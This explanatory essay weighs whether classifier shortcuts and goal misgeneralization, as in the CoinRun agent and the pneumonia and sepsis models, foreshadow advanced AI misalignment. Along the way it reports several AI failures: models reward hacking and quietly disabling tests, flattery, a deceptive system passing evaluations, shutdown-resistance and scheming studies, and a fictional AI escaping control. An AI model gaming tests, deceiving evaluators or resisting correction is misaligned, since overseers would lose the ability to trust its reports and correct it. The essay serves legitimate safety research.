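"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" describes its argument as a "pre-formal" conjecture and warns that many of its concepts remain abstract and informal. A 2025 revision added direct observations, but these come mainly from language models. The classifier cases mostly support the earliest part of the argument, which concerns misleading correlations and wrong targets.

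### Whether findings survive a jump in capability

Using present failures to predict future ones assumes that lessons from today's networks will still apply to much more capable systems. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has defended a general version of this assumption. He accepts that AI systems can gain new abilities that break existing trends, but argues that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far.

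Steinhardt cites adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers discovered these in 2013. Training methods later changed a great deal, but Steinhardt knew of no network that was immune, and the main partial remedy had stayed the same. He also points to the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could yield important insights, but the group discovered restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering.

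This helps the case for early instances only if we know which finding to generalize. The six cases are compatible with two. One is that networks learn unintended rules, which suggests trouble for advanced AI. The other is that networks use the easiest cue when their data is too narrow, which suggests that more varied data would help. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that aligning AI by shaping its training data requires a deep understanding of how data affects a network's internal structure and how that structure determines generalization. It also discusses the alternative views that such understanding is unnecessary for alignment or too hard to achieve.

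Steinhardt's own forecast is fairly optimistic. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the designers intended), he put networks at around 8 in situations that their training had not fully settled, provided the training data was reasonably diverse and the network was already accurate on it. He suggested that a model trained on American photographs might misread a French street sign, but would probably ignore the text or treat the sign as a similar American one. Training data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates does not clearly meet these conditions, so the X-ray failures don't refute his forecast.

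He thinks "do what humans actually want" is one of a fairly small set of natural ways to generalize from human feedback. But he doubts that supervising a system's outputs would be enough to select that generalization, since a deceptive system could produce the same outputs. He hopes that tools for examining the inside of networks could help. One reader objected to the comparison with biology, arguing that the phage group already knew a lot about humans, whereas aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

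### Alignment as generalization to unseen requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) connects the classifier cases to alignment more directly. It begins with its own version of the cow problem, which can arise even if the loss function is exactly right. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, treats this failure and reward hacking as versions of one problem.

The name comes from PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a standard theory of how well a model trained on some examples will do on others from the same source. Aligned-PAC asks instead how well a model that meets some requirements will meet others. A requirement has three parts: a loss $\ell$ that measures errors, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ for the largest acceptable average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this whole package a proxy. If $\mathcal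 T$ is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimizes

$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(h,x)\big]>\tau\;\Big]$$

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. Suppose 99% of the images in a collection show cows in fields and 1% show cows on sand, and a detector recognises every cow in a field but none on sand. Its overall error rate is only 1%. If the designers set two equally weighted requirements, at most 5% errors in fields and at most 5% on sand, the detector violates the second and its score is 0.5. Improving its accuracy in fields would not lower that score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the same point about automated driving, where a model can imitate human drivers more closely on average while responding worse to rare hazards.

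The designers train the model on some requirements and test it on others. The framework gives the number of tests needed for a given level of confidence. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and an evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. By the framework's formula, it is enough to draw 120 fresh requirements, test the model on 35 new examples for each, and approve it only if it meets every threshold. A good model might still fail by chance. If the designers use the results to change the model, they need fresh tests.

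They also describe a training method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements that models still violate, then picks one of the resulting models at random each time the system is used. They prove that the system meets all the training requirements on average over these random choices. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting.

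Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a model must meet before it is likely to meet unseen ones. They also have no general method for choosing requirements that represent what people want, and every guarantee depends on that choice. In the medical cases, if every requirement for the health-risk score had measured cost, the score could have passed any number of them and still been a poor measure of health. The chest-drain shortcut could survive unless some requirement covered patients without drains. An AI might help by proposing requirements, but it could have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

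Sceptics can use this framework too. If misalignment is a generalization problem like the cow detector's, engineers can approach it with familiar tools such as broader data and separate tests. Deceptive alignment would be harder to handle this way, because the tests' guarantees cover only situations drawn from the distributions the evaluators used. A system that recognised the tests and behaved differently elsewhere could pass them all.

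### The weak claim and the strong claim

The case that these are early instances of misalignment combines two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that proxies diverge from designers' intentions by default, so a system trained on one will often do something unintended unless people work to prevent it. The strong claim is that advanced AI systems will pursue harmful goals. Neither Dung nor Ngo and colleagues present the strong claim as certain. Dung concludes that aligning AGI might be very difficult if developers build it in the coming decades, and Ngo and colleagues argue that systems could learn harmful goals unless people make substantial efforts to prevent it.

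At least five further premises lie between the two claims on the route that these authors describe.

| Premise | What the classifier cases contribute |
|---|---|
| Proxies still diverge from intentions in highly capable systems with broad training | Some evidence, all of it from narrow systems |
| The system chooses actions by predicting their outcomes | None |
| Its unintended goal extends to long periods and new situations | None |
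| That goal gives it reasons to gain power or resist correction | None |
| Developers fail to find and correct the problem in time | Some evidence, since several faults reached users before anyone found them |

Suppose someone gives each of these five premises an 80% probability, assuming that the weak claim and the premises above it are true. Together they then have a probability of about 33%. If the classifier cases raise her confidence in the weak claim from 90% to 99%, her probability for the strong claim by this route rises only from about 29% to 32%. If they also raise her probability for the first premise in the table to 90%, it reaches about 36%. Most people in this debate already accept the weak claim, so the cases matter mainly for what they suggest about whether such failures will persist in more capable systems and whether people will detect them in time.

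## The case that these are ordinary errors that engineering fixes

Sceptics can accept that a system trained on a proxy will often do something unintended, but they doubt that such a fault would survive into a powerful system that people rely on. They argue from how organisations adopt technology, developers' incentives to fix faults, and the causes of past failures. They also point to the many networks that learned roughly what their designers wanted.

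### Small tasks before large ones

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but gradual, and regard it as a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs. They also distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. In their view, benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a fault in a model does serious damage only if it gets through the later stages.

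Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The story assumes that people would give great power to a system that takes commands too literally. They imagine a simpler case, in which someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, and they call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

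The pneumonia detector fits this account, since researchers found its shortcut by testing it on another hospital's X-rays before anyone used it on patients. For broader evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, and none were found to use transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that concern for safety already slows adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. But using an old method is only a partial safeguard, because it doesn't correct a target error.

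One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples weakens their argument, because the error got past the developer's tests and reached patients. The health-records company Epic offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for a warning that has to come before the doctor acts. Like the hospital markers on X-rays, this misleading cue was also present in the test data. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious users are slow to adopt complex models, and they expect auditing methods to improve.

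Chatbot developers have missed even obvious faults. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began to behave erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to continue for more than a handful of turns. They note that the stakes were low, which supports their view that early failures tend to happen in less important settings, although failures in hospitals are an exception.

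Gradual deployment works best when failures are easy to see, as they would be with a robot that steals paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually blame the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and neither market forces nor regulators dealt with them promptly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The health-risk score is closer to social media, because a patient who never received extra care had little chance of tracing this to the score.

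A system could also pass early tests by behaving well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem for developers to address during training and throughout deployment. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. If that fails, protections outside the model remain, such as financial controls and computer security. They add that the value of inspecting a model depends on the model's design and on how much people invest in the tools. The classifier cases can't show whether these defences would work, because none of the faulty classifiers was trying to avoid detection.

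Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved that uncertainty. Uncertainty about nuclear war is different because it comes mostly from the unpredictability of events, so more observation is unlikely to resolve it. A speculative risk in this sense is not necessarily small, and it can be well worth investigating.

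If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the uncertainty lies, the classifier cases are a poor way to investigate the paperclip story. The cases show that a network can learn the wrong rule. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would give such a system control over anything important, or that it would be effective enough to do great harm. They concede that reinforcement learning is notorious for misalignment when it maximises a single objective over a long period, and OpenAI's boat-racing program is among their examples. But they expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings.

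### The incentive to repair faults

Even if a faulty system gets past its early tests, its developers usually want it to work. Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, based his optimism on this in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from longtermists, who prioritize the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, which would let people correct systems along the way. He expected researchers to fix the faults properly instead of hacking around them and redeploying.

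In a 2020 summary, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah argued that people will see the problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He thought one likely source of disagreement was whether the field would solve the problems or merely apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He said he did not know why people's intuitions about this differed.

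His biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about how suddenly AI would advance. He thought gradual progress much more likely than a sudden jump, and his optimism depended heavily on this. He put the chance of disaster at 70% if there were a sudden jump, though he said he was far less sure of this figure than of his others. If this figure and his overall estimate of 10% refer to the same outcome, they imply at most a one-in-seven chance of a sudden jump, since 70% of one seventh is 10%.

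Shah was also less worried about competition than many of his colleagues. A developer that races ahead gains a little more control over the future, but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, including the developer. He considered this a bad trade for each competitor, so the stable outcome would be for all of them to be careful. The argument holds only if the advantage from racing is small and competitors agree that the danger is real. He said he would worry more if either condition failed.

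In the discussion below the summary, one commenter used image generation to defend a pessimistic view of how the field fixes its problems. Until about 2014, researchers judged image models mainly by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to real images. They then developed generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produced much more convincing pictures. GANs scored poorly on likelihood and failed to produce entire classes of image, but researchers adopted new measures of quality and kept using GANs. Later fixes reduced the problem but didn't close the gap in likelihood. The commenter feared that AI safety would go the same way, with researchers doing just enough about a known problem to keep increasing capabilities.

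One respondent conceded that the field often works like this, but only where the results don't immediately matter. People who want a few attractive pictures may not care whether a model can produce every kind. The respondent asked for examples of makeshift fixes that had caused serious real-world harm.

Amazon's recruiting model is close to an example, since the company's edits addressed particular words but not the cause. However, Amazon then abandoned the project, as one would expect if developers have good reasons not to rely on a tool they know is faulty.

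Nobody thinks fairness in AI is a solved problem, according to one argument in the same discussion, but people still deploy biased systems because the benefits outweigh the harm. Their continued use therefore doesn't show that developers mistake a superficial fix for a real one, and it is weak evidence of what developers would do about a fault that threatened everyone's lives. People would not ignore extremely compelling evidence that any system above a certain size would kill everyone. On this view, people respond according to how bad a problem would be and how strong the evidence for it is, and the feared faults would be terrible but are not yet clearly real.

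This explanation doesn't fit the health-risk score. According to Obermeyer, nobody had noticed the score's bias, so hospitals could not have weighed it against the score's usefulness and decided to keep it. Even if they had known, the hospitals would have made that decision while patients suffered the harm. Human extinction would kill the developers too, which gives them a much stronger motive to fix faults that could cause it. But they can't fix a fault until someone finds it, so Shah's argument depends on early and convincing warnings as well as good incentives.

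Another commenter doubted that warnings would be enough, since a few people who didn't believe the evidence might be able to build something dangerous. Defenders of Shah's view replied that this assumed a sudden leap in capability, which Shah considered unlikely. One participant, who remained broadly optimistic, reported in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that a week of conversations, mostly with AI governance researchers, had made them less confident that developers would overcome the pressure to race.

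### Neglect or difficulty

When a system fails, the problem may have been hard, or nobody may have put much effort into solving it. Only the first explanation suggests that future systems will be difficult to align even for careful developers. Shah reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives early failures little weight as evidence of difficulty. In Christiano's experience, people usually solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Shah agreed about clean problems but did not think AI risk was one of them, because its central ideas, such as a system "trying" to do something, have no precise definition.

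The same question divided participants in a 2025 debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier reviewed the book critically for the magazine *Asterisk*, and Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025).

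Collier objected that the book presented Sydney, an old failure, as a sign of future danger without mentioning that developers had largely fixed the problem. By the time she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and openly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agreed that the techniques responsible for the fix might not work on more capable and autonomous systems. Harms answered that hostility was only one symptom. He pointed to a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", to conversations that seemed to feed users' delusions, and to coding models that quietly disabled tests. He denied that anyone had solved alignment even for existing language models, and offered to bet on what a survey of alignment researchers would find.

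In the discussion that followed, a defender of the book summarised its argument as saying that safeguards have a long record of failure, so we have little reason to expect success next time. A commenter who took Collier's side replied that this record was mostly evidence about people. The commenter could think of many times when people had dismissed worrying behaviour, but few when they had failed because the technical problem was too hard. In the commenter's view, developers had dealt with Sydney and MechaHitler, and the extreme flattery of one GPT-4 model was a predictable result of its developer's conflicting incentives. Other faults seemed fixable with a little work, because existing models already varied a lot in how much they showed them.

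The defender of the book rejected this reading, saying that many very capable people had worked on these problems for years. Another participant gave a more specific counterexample. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes engaged in blatant reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended task. The companies knew about this before release but could not fix it in time, even though it hurt customers. Anthropic had also reported unwanted behaviour in Opus 4 that, in this participant's view, the company could suppress only with unreliable patches.

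The same participant conceded that none of these problems was extremely hard, that reward hacking had since become less common, and that it was unclear whether such cases were a good guide to catastrophic misalignment. Collier's side responded that companies could have solved reward hacking if they had made it a priority. The decision to release shows that a fix would have taken longer than the company was willing to wait, but not whether this was because the problem was hard or because the company was impatient.

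We can sometimes tell whether a classifier's error came from neglect or from a harder technical problem by looking at what the repair required. Changing what the health-risk model predicted removed most of its bias in a test, so the main obstacle was that nobody had checked. The improvement in commercial face analysis after a public audit also suggests earlier neglect. The antibiotic input in the sepsis tool would be simple to remove once someone noticed it. The X-ray shortcuts look harder to fix, because covering the metal marker would have left plenty of other cues. Experiments on removing shortcuts give more direct evidence of how hard such repairs are.

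Neglect is not a very reassuring explanation in any case. The commenter on Collier's side accepted that people might still cause a disaster through laziness or the pursuit of power. The commenter also pointed out that the claim that alignment is technically hard assumes future systems will have to meet a much higher standard than any system has met so far. A fault in one chatbot release is tolerable if the company can fix it the following month, but a good record of repairs may not be enough if a single serious failure would be irreversible.

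### Counting the successes

If failures are evidence about future AI, so are the cases in which networks learned what their designers intended. Collier made a similar point in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, saying there were also many examples of supervision techniques "working just fine". Researchers have more reason to publish a surprising failure than an expected success, and a list of famous failures leaves out the networks that worked as intended.

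The omission can change the direction of the evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when researchers test a network under new conditions, they find that it learned the intended rule 80% of the time in worlds where advanced AI will be aligned, and 60% of the time in worlds where it won't be. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.20, or 2, in favour of misalignment, and a success has a ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If two networks out of ten fail, the combined ratio is

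$$2^2\times 0.75^8\approx 0.40$$

Someone who initially thought misalignment was 20% likely would raise that to 50% after hearing about only the two failures, but lower it to about 9% after hearing about all ten results. This calculation treats the ten results as independent, which exaggerates both changes, but hearing about only the two failures would still be misleading.

Successes are harder to count than this suggests, because a network that relies on a shortcut still does well on an ordinary test. The pneumonia detector would have counted as a success if nobody had tested it in Indiana, and the sepsis tool would have counted as one on its internal results alone. A fair count should include only networks that researchers have tested under changed conditions, which excludes many with impressive benchmark scores.

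Training language models in English has generalized both well and badly to other languages. The OpenAI model that followed instructions in French after fine-tuning in English did what its developers would have wanted. But companies also trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese, according to a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book quoted below *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Anyone who cites the Portuguese failure as a sign of how AI training generalizes should count the French success too.

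Collier applied the same reasoning to fixes. The book's defenders said that Sable, its fictional AI that escapes its developers' control, had abilities that were a stronger form of behaviour already seen in real models. Collier asked why, in that case, what people had learned from studying those models would not help them contain Sable. If future systems differ sharply from present ones, present failures may be as uninformative as present solutions, but otherwise sceptics can use the solutions as evidence. Collier objected to the book's claim that current approaches are certain to fail. She did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe, and said she would agree that the chance of disaster was unacceptably high.

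Failures can carry over to more capable systems even when repairs do not. The book illustrates this with an alarm that recognises a forbidden thought in English and Spanish but misses it once the AI starts thinking in different concepts. A commenter added the example of a humourless supervisor who can't detect sarcasm. In both cases, the repair deals with one form of the problem, and a more capable system finds or develops another. Amazon's edits to its word list were this kind of repair. Retraining the health-risk model to predict health as well as cost addressed the cause more directly, so sceptics can give it more weight, though someone still had to know the right target.

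## Whether a shortcut is anything like a goal

The fear that a repaired fault will come back in a new form makes most sense for a system with a goal. Such a system directs many different actions towards one outcome and adjusts them when something blocks it or pushes it off course. A classifier takes one input, produces one label and stops. A network that has learned to answer "cow" for grass will mislabel a cow on a beach, but it does nothing to make grass appear in the next photograph. Sceptics can therefore accept every finding about the X-ray models and still object that a wrong rule for labelling pictures differs in kind from a wrong goal.

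### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers usually answer this objection with an experiment on a system that acts. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently.

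In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of the same study, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare this with altering the contrast of the images the agent receives. The agent's skills fail when the contrast changes, but when the coin moves, the agent keeps its skills and only goes to the wrong place.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Because the coin often lies on the way to the right, they also tested a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. They think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. These figures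 are not comparable with those from the original experiment, which used a different baseline. In a simpler check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same.

Agents were less likely to ignore the coin when its position varied even a little in training. Koch and colleagues trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger the share, the less often an agent ran past the coin to the end. One early reader of their graph estimated that 2% was enough to cut this failure to a third, but noticed that the agents also died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere.

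*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still earn close to the highest possible average reward if the situations that distinguish that goal from the right one are rare enough in training. The cow problem is similar, since a rule based on the background failed on only 50 of the 1,000 photographs. The two failures therefore have much the same cause, but it is less clear that a learned shortcut is the same sort of thing as a learned goal.

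The best evidence on this comes from Koch and colleagues, who examined what the coin agent had learned. The agent has an actor, which chooses each move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

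The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same target would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but the intended goal was to reach the coin.

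This makes the coin agent a weaker link between classifiers and goals than it first appears. Returning after a disturbance is one of the usual signs of a goal, and the actor did not return to the wall. "Move right and avoid obstacles" is a rule for choosing the next move from the current picture, much as "cow if there is grass" is a rule for choosing a label. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner. This is harder to describe as a rule like "move right", because a path through a maze often has to turn away from its destination.

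### Skill kept, end changed

Shah and colleagues count competent movement towards the wrong place as goal misgeneralization only if the system is also capable of the intended task in the new setting. They consider a system capable of a task if people could tune it to do the task quickly compared with training it from scratch.

The coin agent's shortcut seems to be something like a goal. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that extracted two possible goals from unlabelled test levels, and a person could then pick the right one. After the agent trained on that goal for another 100,000 steps, 1/2,000 of its original training, its success rate rose to 71.70%. The method is proprietary, though, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

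The clearest example in Shah and colleagues' collection is an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape in an order that changed each time, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although its input included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of skill.

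They also found an example without reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model had to ask for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also covers much simpler systems. One of their examples is a flight-booking program with only three adjustable numbers, the weights it gives to price, stops and night travel. Its user strongly dislikes stops and would also prefer to pay less and fly by day. The program learns from two past choices, and in both the user chose the only non-stop flight, which was a night flight and not the cheapest. Weights that favour expensive night flights fit those choices perfectly, and a program that happens to find such weights may book the worst flight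 available. The term is so broad that applying it to a system, as with Christian's six-parameter parole formula, implies very little about how dangerous the system is.

They also apply the term to the pneumonia detector, describing its intended goal as detecting pneumonia, its misgeneralized goal as detecting the hospital, and its skill as "image feature detection". Whether the detector kept its skill while its goal changed depends almost entirely on that description of the skill.

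If the skill is detecting features in images, it survived in Indiana and only the goal was wrong, since almost any trained image network can still detect features in new images. If the skill is recognising pneumonia, the detector was only moderately good at it to begin with, and it did no worse in Indiana than within either of the two training hospitals. It lost the advantage it had gained from identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. That looks like the loss of a useful cue, without any change of goal.

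Because all the Indiana X-rays came from one network, a detector that could only tell the training hospitals apart would have given most patients there similar scores, for an AUC near 0.5. The real detector did much better, so "detect the hospital" is a poor description of what it was doing.

Researchers can observe the coin agent's skill and its goal separately, by counting how often it dies on the way and recording where it goes. A classifier produces only a label, so they have no second behaviour to check. Koch and colleagues remark that skill and goal are hard to distinguish in supervised learning. Researchers could apply Shah and colleagues' criterion by tuning the faulty detector on a few X-rays from a new hospital and checking whether it learns to recognise pneumonia much faster than an untrained network.

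Some people doubt the distinction even for agents. One commenter on Shah and colleagues' examples called them capability failures because, in the first example, the environment changed and the agent had no way to adapt.

### When it helps to attribute a goal

The coin study, Shah and colleagues, and Dung all use Dennett's predictive notion of a goal, which doesn't require the system to represent the goal explicitly. On this view, the coin agent and the classifier differ in degree. The goal "get to the end of the level" predicts many of the agent's moves in levels it has never encountered. But saying that the pneumonia detector has the goal of finding the hospital adds nothing to the observation that it gives higher scores to X-rays from Mount Sinai. Calling the shortcut a goal therefore gives no reason to expect the persistence or flexibility that people associate with goals.

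Koch and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for the 2022 version of their study. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. One is that the path came from an agent with some goal, and the other is that it came from a "device", which simply maps what it senses to an action. If the two explanations give the path probabilities $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, and both were equally likely beforehand, then

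$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{device}\mid\tau)}=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

They tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Paths that led to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.99 of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of 0.07. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained network, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the researchers' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but does not formally define how low. A classifier's path is a single step from picture to label, so both explanations would probably fit it about equally well.

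*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that people attribute goals too readily. It compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts generated great excitement through anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee called Washoe who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Most researchers had also failed to rule out a simpler explanation, that the apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

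Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theoretical foundations and exaggerates its findings. For example, researchers may tell a model both to achieve its objective at all costs and to shut down, then describe it as resisting shutdown if it sometimes keeps going. A model that was told to recommend one dessert but had also learned that another was better might be just as inconsistent, and people wouldn't find that alarming.

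Language models can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, and researchers have called this "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues compare using that term to claiming that a network that sorts indoor from outdoor scenes knows whether its own computer is indoors.

The coin experiments meet these standards fairly well. The invisible coin, the program that only moved right and the permeable wall are the kinds of controls the ape studies lacked. But the results mostly support the simpler explanation, a habit of moving right. Summerfield and colleagues still list shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization among the reasons to think scheming is possible in theory.

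### What reward does to an agent

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the assumption that a sufficiently capable agent trained with rewards will aim to get reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If it earned reward by eating pizza, for example, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce such agents. In his account, reward changes the network by reinforcing some of its computations, and the resulting agent need not value reward at all.

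The coin agent fits this account, since it was rewarded only for coins but acquired a tendency to move right. *Two notions of a goal*, another essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which determine the feedback it learns from. In CoinRun, collecting the coin was the success metric, and the right-hand end of the level was at most a target state. A classifier has a success metric, its loss, but no obvious target state, because it doesn't act on the things it classifies.

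Turner's argument weakens the simplest way of extending a classifier's target error to advanced AI, which is to assume that a system trained on the wrong measure will try to maximise that measure. But it also implies that designers can't infer an agent's tendencies from the reward they chose, because training may reinforce habits that only happened to accompany success. Shortcuts are a reasonable model of how such habits form, but they don't show how persistently an agent would act on them.

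In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly without having it plan with a model of its environment. The original coin agent was trained this way. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a reply from Gwern Branwen, who investigated the tank story, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the question. Another critic called the agents covered by Turner's argument largely obsolete and argued that language models do optimize reward, citing models that exploit their scoring.

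### Systematic and random errors

If a system pursues a wrong goal, its mistakes should follow a consistent pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such consistency in language models. Several of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

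Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

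Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain this pattern. Among answers to the same science question, those with above-median reasoning length were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

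The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

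Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, classifier shortcuts are a poor model of those failures, because shortcuts are systematic. A standard image classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, so if it labels a cow on a beach as a camel, its error-incoherence on that picture is 0. They associate this kind of error with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a classifier doesn't need a goal to make it. Consistent errors are therefore weak evidence that a system has a goal, while errors with no consistent outcome are better evidence that it doesn't.

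Error-incoherence also measures only the proportion of error that is random, not how much harm the systematic part could do. A model whose errors are mostly random could still cause its worst damage through a rare systematic error.

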